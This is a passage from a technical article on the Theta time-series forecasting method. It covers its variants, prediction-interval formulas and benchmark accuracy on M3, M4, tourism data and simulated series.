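The monthly gain of about 3% persisted, though some of these series may also have been in M3. The modified version lost accuracy at most other frequencies, especially on quarterly data, and was slightly less accurate overall. Its settings suit the monthly data for which they were chosen. The test also does not separate the effect of the third line from the effects of the other changes.

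### Weights that change with the horizon

Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos suggested linking the weights to the forecast horizon but did not test it. The idea has some appeal, because reducing the straight line's weight as the horizon lengthens would imitate a damped trend. With φ = 0.9, for example, the weight would be 90% one period ahead and 42% at 18 periods.

If the second line stayed at θ = 2, however, these weights would also move the level. The latest distance from the trend line would be multiplied by 2(1−w), so the first forecast would include only 0.2 of it. To avoid this, θ has to change with the weight and equal 1/(1−w), which would be 10 for the first period and about 1.7 for the eighteenth. It would be simpler to multiply the drift by a factor that depends on h.

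### Smoothing, curved trends and shrunken seasonal indices

In their 2019 hybrid, Spiliotis and colleagues changed the classical method by smoothing the seasonally adjusted data before forecasting, allowing the trend line to curve, and pulling the seasonal indices towards 1.

The smoothing step looks for sharp bends. For each point it calculates

300 × |Y_{t−1} − 2Y_t + Y_{t+1}| / (Y_{t−1} + Y_t + Y_{t+1})

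which is the size of the second difference as a percentage of the local average. The program finds the point with the largest value and moves it halfway to the midpoint of its two neighbours. Then it recalculates and repeats, until no point exceeds 1%. In the small series the three values are 27%, 39% and 14%, so the first move raises the 11 in period 3 to 12.25. That halves the bend at period 3 and also softens the ones on either side.

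The first and last points have only one neighbour each, so the procedure could not change them, and the forecasts start from the last point. Spiliotis and colleagues therefore extend the series by one period in each direction with a damped trend before smoothing it. Extending it with classical Theta worked about as well, but the naive forecast and a regression line gave much worse results.

After smoothing, hardly any noise is left for SES to filter, so α goes to 1 and the last smoothed value serves as the level. If T_t is the fitted trend, the forecast becomes

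F_{n+h} = Y_n + (1−1/θ)(T_{n+h} − T_n)

where Y_n is now the smoothed value. All the tests used θ = 2, so the forecast adds half of the trend's projected rise. T_t can be a straight line or an exponential, logarithmic, inverse (a constant plus a multiple of 1/t) or power curve. Each has two parameters, as many as the line, and least squares fits them all.

The hybrid shrinks the seasonal indices with one of two established formulas, chosen according to the shape of the indices' distribution. The table shows how each change affected the sMAPE on the 3,003 M3 series.

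| Version | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Theta | 16.73 | 9.29 | 13.87 | 4.92 | 12.81 |
| Exponential trend only | 16.44 | 9.28 | 13.68 | 5.31 | 12.68 |
| Smoothing only | 16.80 | 9.04 | 13.71 | 5.07 | 12.70 |
| Shrunken indices only | 16.73 | 9.28 | 13.79 | 4.92 | 12.77 |
| All three | 16.39 | 8.98 | 13.43 | 5.46 | 12.48 |

The gains roughly add up. On monthly data, the three changes improve accuracy by 0.19, 0.16 and 0.08 points separately and by 0.44 together. Smoothing accounts for most of the quarterly gain, and the exponential trend for nearly all of the yearly one. Both made forecasts of the "other" series worse. This fits the purpose of smoothing, which can do little for data that are already smooth. Spiliotis and colleagues also warn against smoothing before using Holt's method, because it raised that method's overall error from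 14.73% to 15.00%. Smoothing makes the latest local movement look like a clean trend, which Holt's method then extends. Theta avoids this because it takes its trend from the whole series.

The overall figures are lower than those in the 2016 study by Fiorucci and colleagues because they weight every series equally, whereas that study weighted every forecast equally. With the 2016 weighting, the full hybrid would score about 12.71%, compared with 12.90% for DOTM. The hybrid does better than DOTM on quarterly and monthly data but worse on yearly and "other" data. The exponential curve was the best of the five on these same test series, so some of the hybrid's lead is probably luck.

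Spiliotis and colleagues see room for larger gains from choosing the curve separately for each series. Of the six versions they ranked (the five curves and their average), the exponential was the most accurate on 41% of the series, the inverse on 28% and the straight line on only 19%. These percentages probably exaggerate the opportunity. An inverse curve is almost flat by the end of a long series, and its overall error of 13.42% is practically the same as the 13.43% for SES. Its 28% is therefore mostly made up of series where a flat forecast happened to do best. On rising series the exponential version gives the steepest forecasts, and the most extreme forecast in a group will often be either the best or the worst. Although the exponential version came first far more often than the straight line, their average ranks were almost the same, at 3.05 and 3.07.

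A second test used only three-year windows of data, which moved through each quarterly and monthly series one period at a time. Smoothing and shrinkage together left the straight-line version's average error unchanged at 13.77% and lowered the exponential version's from 13.61% to 13.56%. Spiliotis and colleagues conclude that the approach also benefits such local models, but these two versions show almost no benefit. They also acknowledge that a method that smooths away short-term movements cannot predict them.

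### The generalised Theta method

In *Generalizing the Theta method for automatic forecasting*, Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Makridakis (2020) dropped the smoothing and automated the remaining choices. Their method allows straight and exponential trends, estimates θ, and can multiply the components instead of adding them.

The multiplicative theta line is

Z_t = Y_t^θ × T_t^(1−θ)

Taking logarithms turns this into the ordinary formula for a theta line, applied to log Y_t and log T_t. SES forecasts Z_t, and if ℓ_n(θ) is its last level, the combined forecast is

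F_{n+h} = ℓ_n(θ)^(1/θ) × T_{n+h}^(1−1/θ)

With an exponential trend, the forecasts grow by a constant percentage per period, and the trend weight now applies to the growth rate. An exponential curve fitted to the small series grows by 13.7% per period. The table uses θ = 2 and α = 1, so every forecast starts from the latest value of 17.

| Trend and combination | 1 period ahead | 5 ahead | 10 ahead |
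|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, additive | 17.85 | 21.25 | 25.50 |
| Exponential, multiplicative | 18.13 | 23.44 | 32.31 |
| Exponential, additive | 18.13 | 24.42 | 38.53 |

The additive version rises fastest at long horizons because it adds half of a growing amount, while the multiplicative version compounds at about half the growth rate. An exponential trend can be risky for forecasts far ahead, but it is the safer choice for a falling series because the curve approaches zero without crossing it.

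The replication page for a later article, *The R codes*, includes the full program, which works as follows.

1. Divide the series by its mean and, if it has at least three years of data, test it for seasonality.
2. List the candidate models. A positive series without a season gets three: linear additive, exponential additive and exponential multiplicative. A seasonal one gets five, because the first two can go with either additive or multiplicative seasonal adjustment, while the third is used only with multiplicative adjustment.
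3. For each candidate, find the θ between 1 and 3 that gives the smallest average absolute one-step error on the fitting data.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest such error, and set any negative forecasts to zero.

The program never combines a straight line multiplicatively, since the line could cross zero and make the powers undefined. It uses only linear additive models for a series that contains zeros or negative values.

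valeman, in *AutoTheta*, a copy of the method's code on GitHub, describes the selection rule as "simple validation criteria", but the program does not hold back any data. It therefore shares OTM's bias towards the trend. The upper limit of 3 contains the damage by keeping the trend weight at or below two thirds, but it would hurt on data like the telephone series. Nixtla's function of the same name is the separate procedure described earlier.

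Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Makridakis tested the method on the series of the M, M3 and M4 competitions and found it more accurate than classical Theta. It also beat other well-known methods on yearly series, the only frequency for which they claim this. An earlier modification of Theta, called 4Theta, took part in M4. According to *M4 methods*, a copy of the competition's code repository, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos submitted it while they were among the organisers.

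*The R codes* gives results for the yearly M4 series, six years ahead. The last row is a newer model.

| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Theta | 14.60 | 3.38 |
| Generalised Theta | 13.80 | 3.18 |
| DOTM | 13.68 | 3.08 |
| Structural Theta | 13.51 | 3.05 |

The generalised method improved on classical Theta by almost 6% on both measures. DOTM did slightly better, using only a straight line and without selecting among models. Adjusting the trend weight therefore seems enough to achieve most of the improvement on yearly data, and it is hard to see a separate benefit from the curves.

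### Structural Theta

The model in the last row comes from Sbrana and Silvestrini (2025), in *The structural Theta method and its predictive performance in the M4-Competition*. In SES with drift, a single error both disturbs the observation and moves the level. Structural Theta has two separate errors:

Y_t = L_t + ε_t

L_t = L_{t−1} + b + η_t

Here ε_t is noise that affects only one observation, and η_t is a lasting shock to the level. The forecaster uses maximum likelihood to estimate the drift b and the variance ratio q = Var(η_t)/Var(ε_t), and doesn't need to construct theta lines, fit a line or halve its slope.

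The Kalman filter, a standard procedure for updating an estimate as data arrive, then calculates the level. It works like SES with a smoothing weight that starts near 1, when almost nothing is known about the level, and settles at the α that satisfies q = α²/(1−α). For q = 0.5, the weight settles at 0.5. On a long series, the point forecasts are therefore the same as those from SES with a freely estimated drift, the model Hyndman and Billah had recommended. The larger early weights matter much only on short series.

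That makes the good result puzzling at first, because SES with free drift did badly on M3 by sMAPE. The published program takes the absolute value of the drift, so its forecasts can rise or stay flat but never fall, which may account for some of the difference. For a steadily declining series, it can at best repeat roughly the latest value. This restriction rules out forecasts that extend a decline too far, which sMAPE penalises most, and it suits any collection in which most series grow. It is unclear how much of the lead over DOTM comes from the second error and how much from the restriction. Running the program with the sign left free would settle this.

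The page also reports a simulation with 10,000 artificial series of 60 observations each, in which the data fluctuate around a rising line and return to it slowly. Averaged over forecasts one to six periods ahead, the scaled root mean squared error was 1.062 for structural Theta, 1.090 for automatic ARIMA and 1.103 for automatic ETS. Because every simulated line slopes upward, this test also could not show how much the restriction harms accuracy. Sbrana and Silvestrini report that their model also outperformed all the other Theta variants on all 100,000 M4 series taken together.

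*Extending the Theta forecasting method to GLMs, GAMs, GLMBoost and attention* (R-bloggers, 2025) brings other kinds of regression into the method. These include robust regressions, which are less sensitive to outliers, and additive models, which can follow a smooth curve of any shape. The test covered about 28,000 series from the M1, M3, M4 (yearly only) and tourism competitions. The post calls the results "highly competitive" with the original method, especially on the tourism and yearly M4 data, which is a weaker claim than consistent improvement. The attention mechanism, which is borrowed from neural networks and weights past observations, was still a work in progress.

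### Forecasting several series together

All these versions treat each series on its own. Thomakos and Nikolopoulos (2015), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series with the Theta Method*, extended their theory for unit-root series to several series at once and examined when forecasting them jointly should work better than forecasting them separately.

The main idea follows from their formula for a single series, in which θ is the share of the latest unusual change that should recur. For two series, θ becomes a 2×2 matrix Θ:

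F_{n+1} = Y_n + μ + Θ(Y_n − Y_{n−1} − μ)

Y_n and μ are now vectors with one entry per series. The diagonal entries of Θ measure how much each series repeats its own changes. The other two entries measure how much an unusual change in one series carries over to the next change in the other. If both are zero, the joint forecast is the same as two separate ones.

So the joint method improves the forecast of a series A only if the latest change in another series B helps to predict A's next change beyond what A's own past can predict. It is not enough for the two series to move together in the same period. Suppose the changes in A have an autocorrelation of 0.2, and changes in A and B in the same period have a correlation of 0.5. If B's change has a correlation of 0.4 with A's next change, the joint forecast lowers the expected squared error for A by 12.5%. If that correlation is 0.1, the gain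 is zero, because A's own past already accounts for it (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues note in their survey that this work also relates the multivariate method to cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without limit but some combination of them, such as the gap between two prices for the same good, keeps returning to a stable value. The connection is easiest to see in the version of Theta that pulls a series towards a constant. With a matrix in place of θ, it reads

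F_{n+1} = Y_n − (I − Θ)(Y_n − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. If Θ = I, nothing is pulled back and each series simply repeats its latest value. Between these extremes, I − Θ can have a form that responds only to the gap. Suppose two prices that are equal on average stand at 102 and 98, and each usually closes a quarter of the gap in the next period. With rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) in Θ, the forecasts are 101 and 99. Separate forecasts would miss this, because neither price alone contains the information that they are 4 apart. A model that uses only the latest changes would miss it too.

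The main drawback is the number of coefficients. Two series need four and ten series need a hundred, all estimated from the same short histories, so noise can easily outweigh a modest gain. Thomakos and Nikolopoulos evaluated only the two-series form, in simulations and on real macroeconomic and financial data. They judged this enough evidence that the method suits joint forecasting, and left forecasting more than two series to later work.

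## Prediction intervals for Theta forecasts

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 80%. The original Theta method gives only single predicted values, called point forecasts, because it makes no assumption about how the data vary around them. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* explains that smoothing methods in general produce only point forecasts, while the matching statistical models produce the same forecasts and a distribution around them. *Unmasking the Theta Method* showed that the matching model for classical Theta is SES with drift, so that model's intervals can be used for Theta too.

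### The variance formula

In SES with drift, each new value equals the previous level plus the drift b plus an error, and a share α of that error stays in the level. The value h periods ahead is therefore

Y_{n+h} = L_n + hb + α(ε_{n+1} + … + ε_{n+h−1}) + ε_{n+h}

The first two terms are the forecast, and the rest is the forecast error. The final error counts in full, while each of the h−1 errors before it counts only through its lasting share α. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², their variances add up to

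[1 + (h−1)α²]σ²

Fiorucci and colleagues give the same formula for OTM. With normally distributed errors, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the forecast, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. Neither b nor θ appears in the formula, so plain SES, classical Theta and OTM give intervals of the same width if α and σ are the same.

The table shows how far an 80% interval extends on each side of the forecast when σ = 10.

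| α | 1 period ahead | 6 ahead | 12 ahead | 18 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |

With α = 0.1, nearly all of each shock disappears by the next period, so a forecast 18 months ahead is almost as certain as one for next month. With α = 0.9, most of each shock is permanent, and the interval is almost four times as wide at 18 months as at one month.

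The statsmodels reference page *ThetaModelResults.prediction_intervals* gives a different variance, σ²[1 + (h−1)(1 + (α−1)²)]. The square looks misplaced, since (1 + (α−1))² equals α². The two formulas agree at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 the documented one makes the interval for 18 periods ahead more than five times as wide. It also makes intervals wider as α falls, when they should get narrower.

### What the formula leaves out

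The formula accounts only for future errors and treats everything estimated from the data as exact. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, call this the "plug-in" method and propose two alternatives that allow for sampling error in the parameters. Their work applies here because SES with drift is an ARIMA model.

Error in the slope matters most at long horizons because the forecast multiplies it by h, so the variance it adds grows with h². For a random walk, where α = 1, the formula gives a variance of hσ². By the earlier shrinkage calculation, using half the fitted slope adds 0.3h²σ²/n for the noise in the slope and h²μ²/4 for the missing half of the true drift μ. The table compares these additions with the formula's variance when σ is five times the drift, and shows how often an 80% interval would contain the outcome.

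| Series and horizon | Added error, half the slope | Actual coverage | Added error, full slope | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 observations, 6 ahead | 15% | 77% | 38% | 72% |
| 115 observations, 18 ahead | 23% | 75% | 19% | 76% |

With half the slope, most of the added error on the longer series comes from the part of the drift that the method omits.

Error in estimating α directly changes the width of the interval. Suppose the true α is 0.5 and σ is known. Eighteen periods ahead, an estimate of 0.3 makes the interval 31% too narrow, and an estimate of 0.7 makes it 33% too wide. An 80% interval would cover 63% of outcomes in the first case and 91% in the second, an average of 77%, so the two errors do not cancel out. In OTM, estimating θ adds another source of error. If the program sets the trend weight to 1 when it should be one half, the 18-period-ahead forecast is off by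 nine times the fitted slope, and the interval formula does not account for this error.

The estimate of σ can also be too small, because the program chose the parameters to make the past errors small. Fiorucci and colleagues use the maximum likelihood estimate, which divides the sum of squared errors by n. Dividing by n−3 instead, to allow for the three fitted parameters, would widen the intervals by 9% for a series of 19 observations.

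Hyndman's forecast package estimates σ from plain SES, without the drift. SES lags behind a trending series, which raises this estimate and makes the intervals somewhat wider. With α = 0.5 and a drift of one fifth of the true σ, they are about 8% wider, which offsets some of the omissions.

Errors in estimating the seasonal indices also affect the forecasts, and the formula ignores them too. If the true December index is 1.25 and the estimate is 1.30, every December forecast is 4% too high, at any horizon. Hyndman's code also multiplies the forecast by the seasonal index without changing the width of the interval. In a month with an index of 1.25, the errors of a multiplicative series are 25% larger than in the seasonally adjusted data, so a nominal 80% interval would cover only about 70% of outcomes. In a month with an index of 0.8, it would cover 89%. Average coverage over the year can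 look reasonable even when the intervals are too narrow in the peak months, when a shop most needs to know how much stock to hold.

### Simulated paths for DOTM

In DOTM, a shock changes the level and also the trend line that the model refits each period. Its effect therefore depends on when it arrives and how long the series is, and Fiorucci and colleagues describe the variance as hard to write analytically. They simulate it instead:

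1. Calculate the forecast for the next period and add a random error drawn from the fitted distribution.
2. Treat the result as a new observation and update the level, mean, slope and intercept.
3. Repeat until the last horizon, which completes one possible future path.
4. Generate many such paths. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated values at each horizon are the limits of the 80% interval.

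For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17, with θ = 2 and α = 0.5, the forecasts for periods 6 and 7 are 16.65 and 17.29. Suppose a simulated path has an error of +2 in period 6. The level rises by 1, as it would in SES with drift, but the fitted slope also rises, to 1.78 instead of 1.49. The forecast for period 7 becomes 18.57, an increase of 1.28, compared with 1 under SES with drift. Five periods ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.71σ, compared with 1.41σ from the formula for SES with drift.

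This difference shrinks quickly as the series gets longer, because each new observation has less effect on the slope. With 19 observations and the same parameters, the interval for six periods ahead is only about 4% wider than the formula gives.

The accuracy of the limits also depends on the number of simulated paths. With 200 paths, a limit meant to have 10% of outcomes below it could easily have 6% or 14%. With 10,000 paths, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points.

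Simulation alone does not fix the plug-in problem, because every path uses the same estimates of α, θ and σ. The forecTheta package partly addresses this with bagging, which the manual by Fiorucci and colleagues describes. The program splits the series into trend, season and remainder, then shuffles blocks of the remainder to create alternative versions of the series, 100 by default. It fits the model to each version and simulates at least 10,000 paths in total. Because the estimates of α and θ vary between versions, the intervals reflect some of the uncertainty about them. They probably still understate the uncertainty about the slope, since every version has the same extracted trend. The manual says bagging usually makes forecasts and intervals considerably more accurate, but gives no figures.

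### Building intervals from past errors

Another approach is to build the forecast distribution from the errors of past forecasts. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (August 2026) tested this on Theta, automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*. They used 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition, each cut to its last 324 months. The models forecast each month of the 12-month test period at the end of the series from 1 to 12 months ahead, which gave about 2.07 million comparisons per method.

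They compared four ways of turning errors into a distribution:

- Historical simulation adds the percentiles of past errors to the forecast.
- Conformal prediction does the same with absolute errors, so its intervals are symmetric.
- Quantile regression fits a separate straight line for each percentile, relating past outcomes to past forecasts.
- A GARCH model lets the variance of the errors change over time and assumes that they are normal.

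Each method used either in-sample errors, the residuals of a model fitted to all the available data, or out-of-sample errors. To get out-of-sample errors, the researchers refitted the model every month from month 72 onwards and recorded its error one month ahead. For longer horizons, they widened the distributions in the proportions given by each model's variance formula, which for Theta is the one derived above.

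The benchmark was the normal distribution that the forecast package supplies. The accuracy measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the predicted distribution and the outcome. A distribution scores better when it is narrow and close to the outcome. The table shows Theta's average improvement over the benchmark across the 12 horizons.

| Method | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
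|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 4.59% | 3.48% |
| Historical simulation | 3.10% | 2.58% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.56% | 2.33% |
| GARCH | 2.08% | 1.15% |

For Theta, quantile regression on in-sample errors had the best average rank at all 12 horizons. It takes 0.12 seconds per series, about 14 times as long as the Theta forecast. Out-of-sample errors require another 1.8 seconds of refitting, unless the forecaster has kept a record of old forecasts. In-sample historical simulation achieves about two thirds of the gain in 0.2 milliseconds, which may suit a firm with millions of series.

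In-sample errors did better, which is surprising because they normally understate real forecast errors. Zaborowski and colleagues point out that the out-of-sample version had 72 fewer errors to learn from. Another possible reason, for Theta, is that the forecast package's residuals leave out the drift. Suppose a series rises by 1 every month and α = 0.5. The SES residuals then average 2, while Theta's actual one-month-ahead errors average 1. Twelve months ahead, Theta forecasts 6.5 too low because it projects only half the slope. Shifting the forecast up by 2 instead of 1 corrects more of that shortfall, but it overshoots one month ahead. This fits the finding that the advantage of in-sample errors generally grows with the horizon, especially for Theta. It also suggests that part of the improvement comes from moving the centre of the distribution rather than from a better width.

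The study reports neither coverage nor interval scores, so the 4.59% gain does not show whether 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes. All its series have 27 years of monthly data, and Zaborowski and colleagues expect smaller benefits at lower frequencies. A yearly series with 19 observations has far too few errors to estimate their extreme percentiles.

### How often the intervals contain the outcome

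*Foundation or Formula?*, the simulation study from September 2026, measures the coverage of 80% intervals for 36 combinations of process and series length. On average, the share of outcomes inside the intervals differed from the nominal 0.80 by 0.127 for Theta and 0.066 for automatic ARIMA. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, so intervals that are too wide count as much as those that are too narrow.

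The study also covers two sets of real data: 1,000 monthly M4 series forecast 18 months ahead, and 101 US macroeconomic series forecast from January 2025 to June 2026. The interval score in the table is the width of the interval, plus ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit if the outcome falls outside. The study scales the score as it does MASE, and lower scores are better. TimesFM-3 is a pre-trained forecasting model from Google.

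| Method | Average miss, simulations | Coverage, M4 | Interval score, M4 | Coverage, macroeconomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.127 | 72.3% | 5.36 | 84.3% |
| DOTM | – | 72.8% | 5.27 | – |
| Automatic ETS | 0.101 | 78.4% | 4.98 | 90.8% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.066 | 77.9% | 4.91 | 91.3% |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.089 | 78.9% | 4.76 | 88.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.047 | 76.1% | 4.54 | 83.8% |

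On the M4 series, Theta's intervals contained the outcome less often than those of any other method in the table, and DOTM's were hardly better. Intervals from an average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA contained the outcome close to 80% of the time, so a forecaster who wants to keep Theta could include it in such a combination.

On the macroeconomic series, by contrast, Theta's narrower intervals happened to come closer to 80% coverage than those of ETS or ARIMA, which were too wide. The training data covered 2005 to 2024, including the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the intervals probably allowed for larger errors than occurred in the calmer test period.

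In the simulations, Theta had a worse interval score than automatic ARIMA on eight of the nine processes. The gap was largest where the seasonal pattern changes over time, with 16.77 for Theta and 5.65 for ARIMA. Theta's intervals there were centred on the wrong values, so no reasonable width would have corrected them.

Theta scored better (7.13 against 7.53) on only one process, which has a sudden jump in level within the known data. All the classical methods covered at least 96.6% of outcomes for this process, because the jump inflates the estimate of σ. With 96 observations, a single error ten times the usual size roughly doubles the average squared error and makes the intervals about 40% wider.

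In a separate run with longer forecasts, Theta's coverage rose with the horizon, from 73.1% over the first 12 steps to 76.8% over steps 25 to 48, while automatic ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. The omitted slope error would not explain Theta's rise. Several of the simulated processes fluctuate around a fixed mean, so their forecast errors stop growing after a while. SES with drift assumes that errors keep growing, so its intervals are too wide at long horizons on such data, which can hide intervals that are too narrow elsewhere.

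## How accurate Theta forecasts are against other methods

### The M3 ranking

Theta's reputation for accuracy comes mainly from the M3 competition, where it had the lowest average sMAPE of 24 methods tested on the same 3,003 series. The table compares it with the main commercial programs. The published sMAPE weights every forecast equally, while the other columns weight every series equally.

| Method | Published sMAPE (%) | sMAPE, series weighted equally (%) | MASE | MAPE (%) |
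|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 | 1.39 | 17.42 |
| ForecastPro | 13.19 | 13.06 | 1.47 | 18.00 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 13.09 | 1.42 | 17.35 |
| ForecastPro, ARIMA models only | 14.01 | 13.72 | 1.54 | 19.13 |
| Autobox, best of three entries | 14.41 | 13.82 | 1.51 | 18.23 |

Theta's lead over ForecastPro was small, at 0.18 points (1.4%), but larger than the 0.10-point difference between two programs for the same method on the yearly series. ForecastX was slightly ahead of Theta on MAPE. Theta's lead over simpler methods was clearer. On monthly series, its error was 5.1% lower than that of the damped trend and 9.5% lower than that of SES.

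Theta ranked first on the quarterly and monthly series and second on the "other" group. Its sMAPE was 13.85% on monthly series, about 9.0% on quarterly series and 4.4% on the "other" group. Castle and colleagues give 16.97% for the yearly submission. Fiorucci and colleagues ran the two-line version and got 9.23% on quarterly series and 4.93% on the "other" group. Part of Theta's success on these two groups therefore seems to come from the inventors' special settings rather than the classical method.

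Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, tested the competition's results for statistical significance. They found that some methods were significantly better than others, and that a method's complexity was unrelated to its accuracy. Methods that did well on one error measure also tended to do well on the others, and this relationship was significant. The organisers had claimed that a combination of methods beats its members. Koning and colleagues considered this unproven, but they did not show that combining doesn't help, and later results favour combinations.

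Free software can now match Theta on these data. With every series weighted equally, the automatic ETS and ARIMA procedures in R have average errors of 13.07% and 13.57%. A simple average of their forecasts has an error of 12.77%, almost the same as Theta's 12.76%. The optimised versions are also more accurate than the classical method. In the 2016 test, DOTM's sMAPE was about 1% lower.

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared popular early machine learning methods with eight statistical methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon and on both error measures. This result is now a poor guide to neural networks in general, because the comparison did not include today's large pre-trained models.

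### Theta as a benchmark in M4

The M4 competition ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) write in *The M4 Competition* that the competition aimed to include more series and more methods, and to evaluate prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. This time Theta was included as a benchmark.

The organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA). To calculate it, they divided a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive2, which is the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data, and averaged the two ratios. An OWA of 0.90 means an error about 10% below that of Naive2. Over all the series, Theta scored 0.897. Another benchmark, Comb, which averages SES, Holt's method and the damped trend, scored 0.898. The winning entry scored 0.821, so its error was about 8% lower than Theta's.

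Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network won. Its network learns from many series at once, whereas Theta uses only the series it is forecasting. FFORMA, which came second, combines several methods with weights that depend on features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, none of the six purely machine-learning entries beat Comb and only one beat Naive2.

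Several of the ten best entries used Theta or one of its variants. Theta is among the methods that FFORMA combines, and it was also part of the seventh-placed entry, by Shaub. The combination by Fiorucci and Louzada came fifth, and the median of four methods by Petropoulos and Svetunkov, which includes DOTM, came sixth. Legaki and Koutsouri came eighth with Theta applied to transformed data. They used the Box–Cox transformation,

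Y(λ) = (Y^λ − 1)/λ

which leaves the shape of the series unchanged at λ = 1 and becomes the logarithm as λ approaches 0. With logarithms, the method halves the growth rate instead of the absolute slope. When Castle and colleagues estimated λ for the M4 series, most values were close to 0 or 1. They therefore replaced the estimation with a simple choice between logarithms and the original values. Their rule deliberately favours logarithms and selected them for about 97% of the yearly series.

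The official M4 ranking depends on how much weight each type of data gets. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4, while only 359 series are weekly and 414 hourly. A software tutorial, *M4 forecasting competition*, recalculated the ranking with equal weight for each frequency. The entry by Pawlikowski and colleagues rose from third to first, and Smyl's hybrid came third. Castle and colleagues also found that accuracy rankings can change when methods are tested on a different part of the same yearly series. A gap of one or two percent between methods may therefore not appear in other data, even if it is an average over thousands of series.

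### Tourism and business data

Tourism series usually have strong seasonal patterns, which test how Theta handles seasonality, a part of the method that its optimised versions do not change. The organisers of the 2010 tourism forecasting competition used Theta as a benchmark. The blog Free Range Statistics later compared three functions from R's forecast package on well over a thousand quarterly and monthly series from that competition and the first M competition.

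Theta was systematically less accurate than ETS and stlm, which were close to each other. Theta uses fixed seasonal indices, ETS includes a changing season in its model, and stlm removes a season that can change over time and then applies exponential smoothing. The blog's author suspects that the fixed seasonal adjustment made Theta less accurate but did not test Theta with a different one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the adjustment from that of the trend.

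R-bloggers' *Forecasting benchmark dynrmf a new serious competitor in town vs theta method* (2025) compares Theta with dynrmf, a function that fits a regression to past values of the series. On the tourism data, dynrmf was significantly better on MAPE and MASE. The two did not differ significantly on mean absolute error or, at the 5% level, on root mean squared error. The last two measures are in the units of the data, so series with large values dominate them. Theta's forecasts were less biased in percentage terms. The post reports a stronger advantage for dynrmf on the M3 data, where Theta had its best-known success.

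Evidence on business data is mixed. Theta did well on the monthly M3 series, a third of which describe single firms or products, but came last in two of three comparisons on the telephone circuit data. There is little evidence for weekly data, because Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos tested the classical method on their weekly series against only their own modification of it.

### Nine known processes and a pre-trained model

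When Theta is compared with newer methods on competition data, nobody knows which process produced the series, and a pre-trained model may have been trained on them. *Foundation or Formula?* avoided both problems by generating new series to compare classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released on 31 August 2026. TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters, was trained on more than a trillion time points, and forecasts a new series without further fitting.

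The researchers generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), giving 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Each method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the observations. The researchers fixed the processes, methods and tests before making forecasts, but chose the summary measures in the next table afterwards. For each scenario, they divided each method's average MASE by that of the most accurate method.

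| Method | Scenarios in which it was best | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic ETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |

Theta had the highest median ratio of the six methods. The 95% intervals for the difference between Theta and TimesFM-3 favoured TimesFM-3 in 28 scenarios and Theta in one. DOTM did not do much better. TimesFM-3 was more accurate in 28 of the 29 scenarios where the two differed significantly, and DOTM's worst ratio was 4.66.

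These totals don't show the large differences between processes. The next table gives Theta's error as a multiple of the best method's, calculated from the study's average MASE for each scenario.

| Process | 24 observations | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a fixed mean, AR(1) | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Returns to a fixed mean, ARMA(1,1) | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Wanders with a drift, ARIMA(1,1,1) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
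| Seasonal pattern that drifts | 4.03 | 1.92 | 3.28 | 4.69 |
| Level, trend and season that adapt slowly | 2.77 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in level | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| S-shaped growth | 2.94 | 3.01 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Intermittent demand, mostly zeros | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Fixed mean with changing volatility | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

Theta did best, relative to the other methods, on the series that wander with a drift, which SES with drift describes at least approximately. Theta ranked first there by a narrow margin, with a MASE of 4.18 against 4.25 for the naive forecast.

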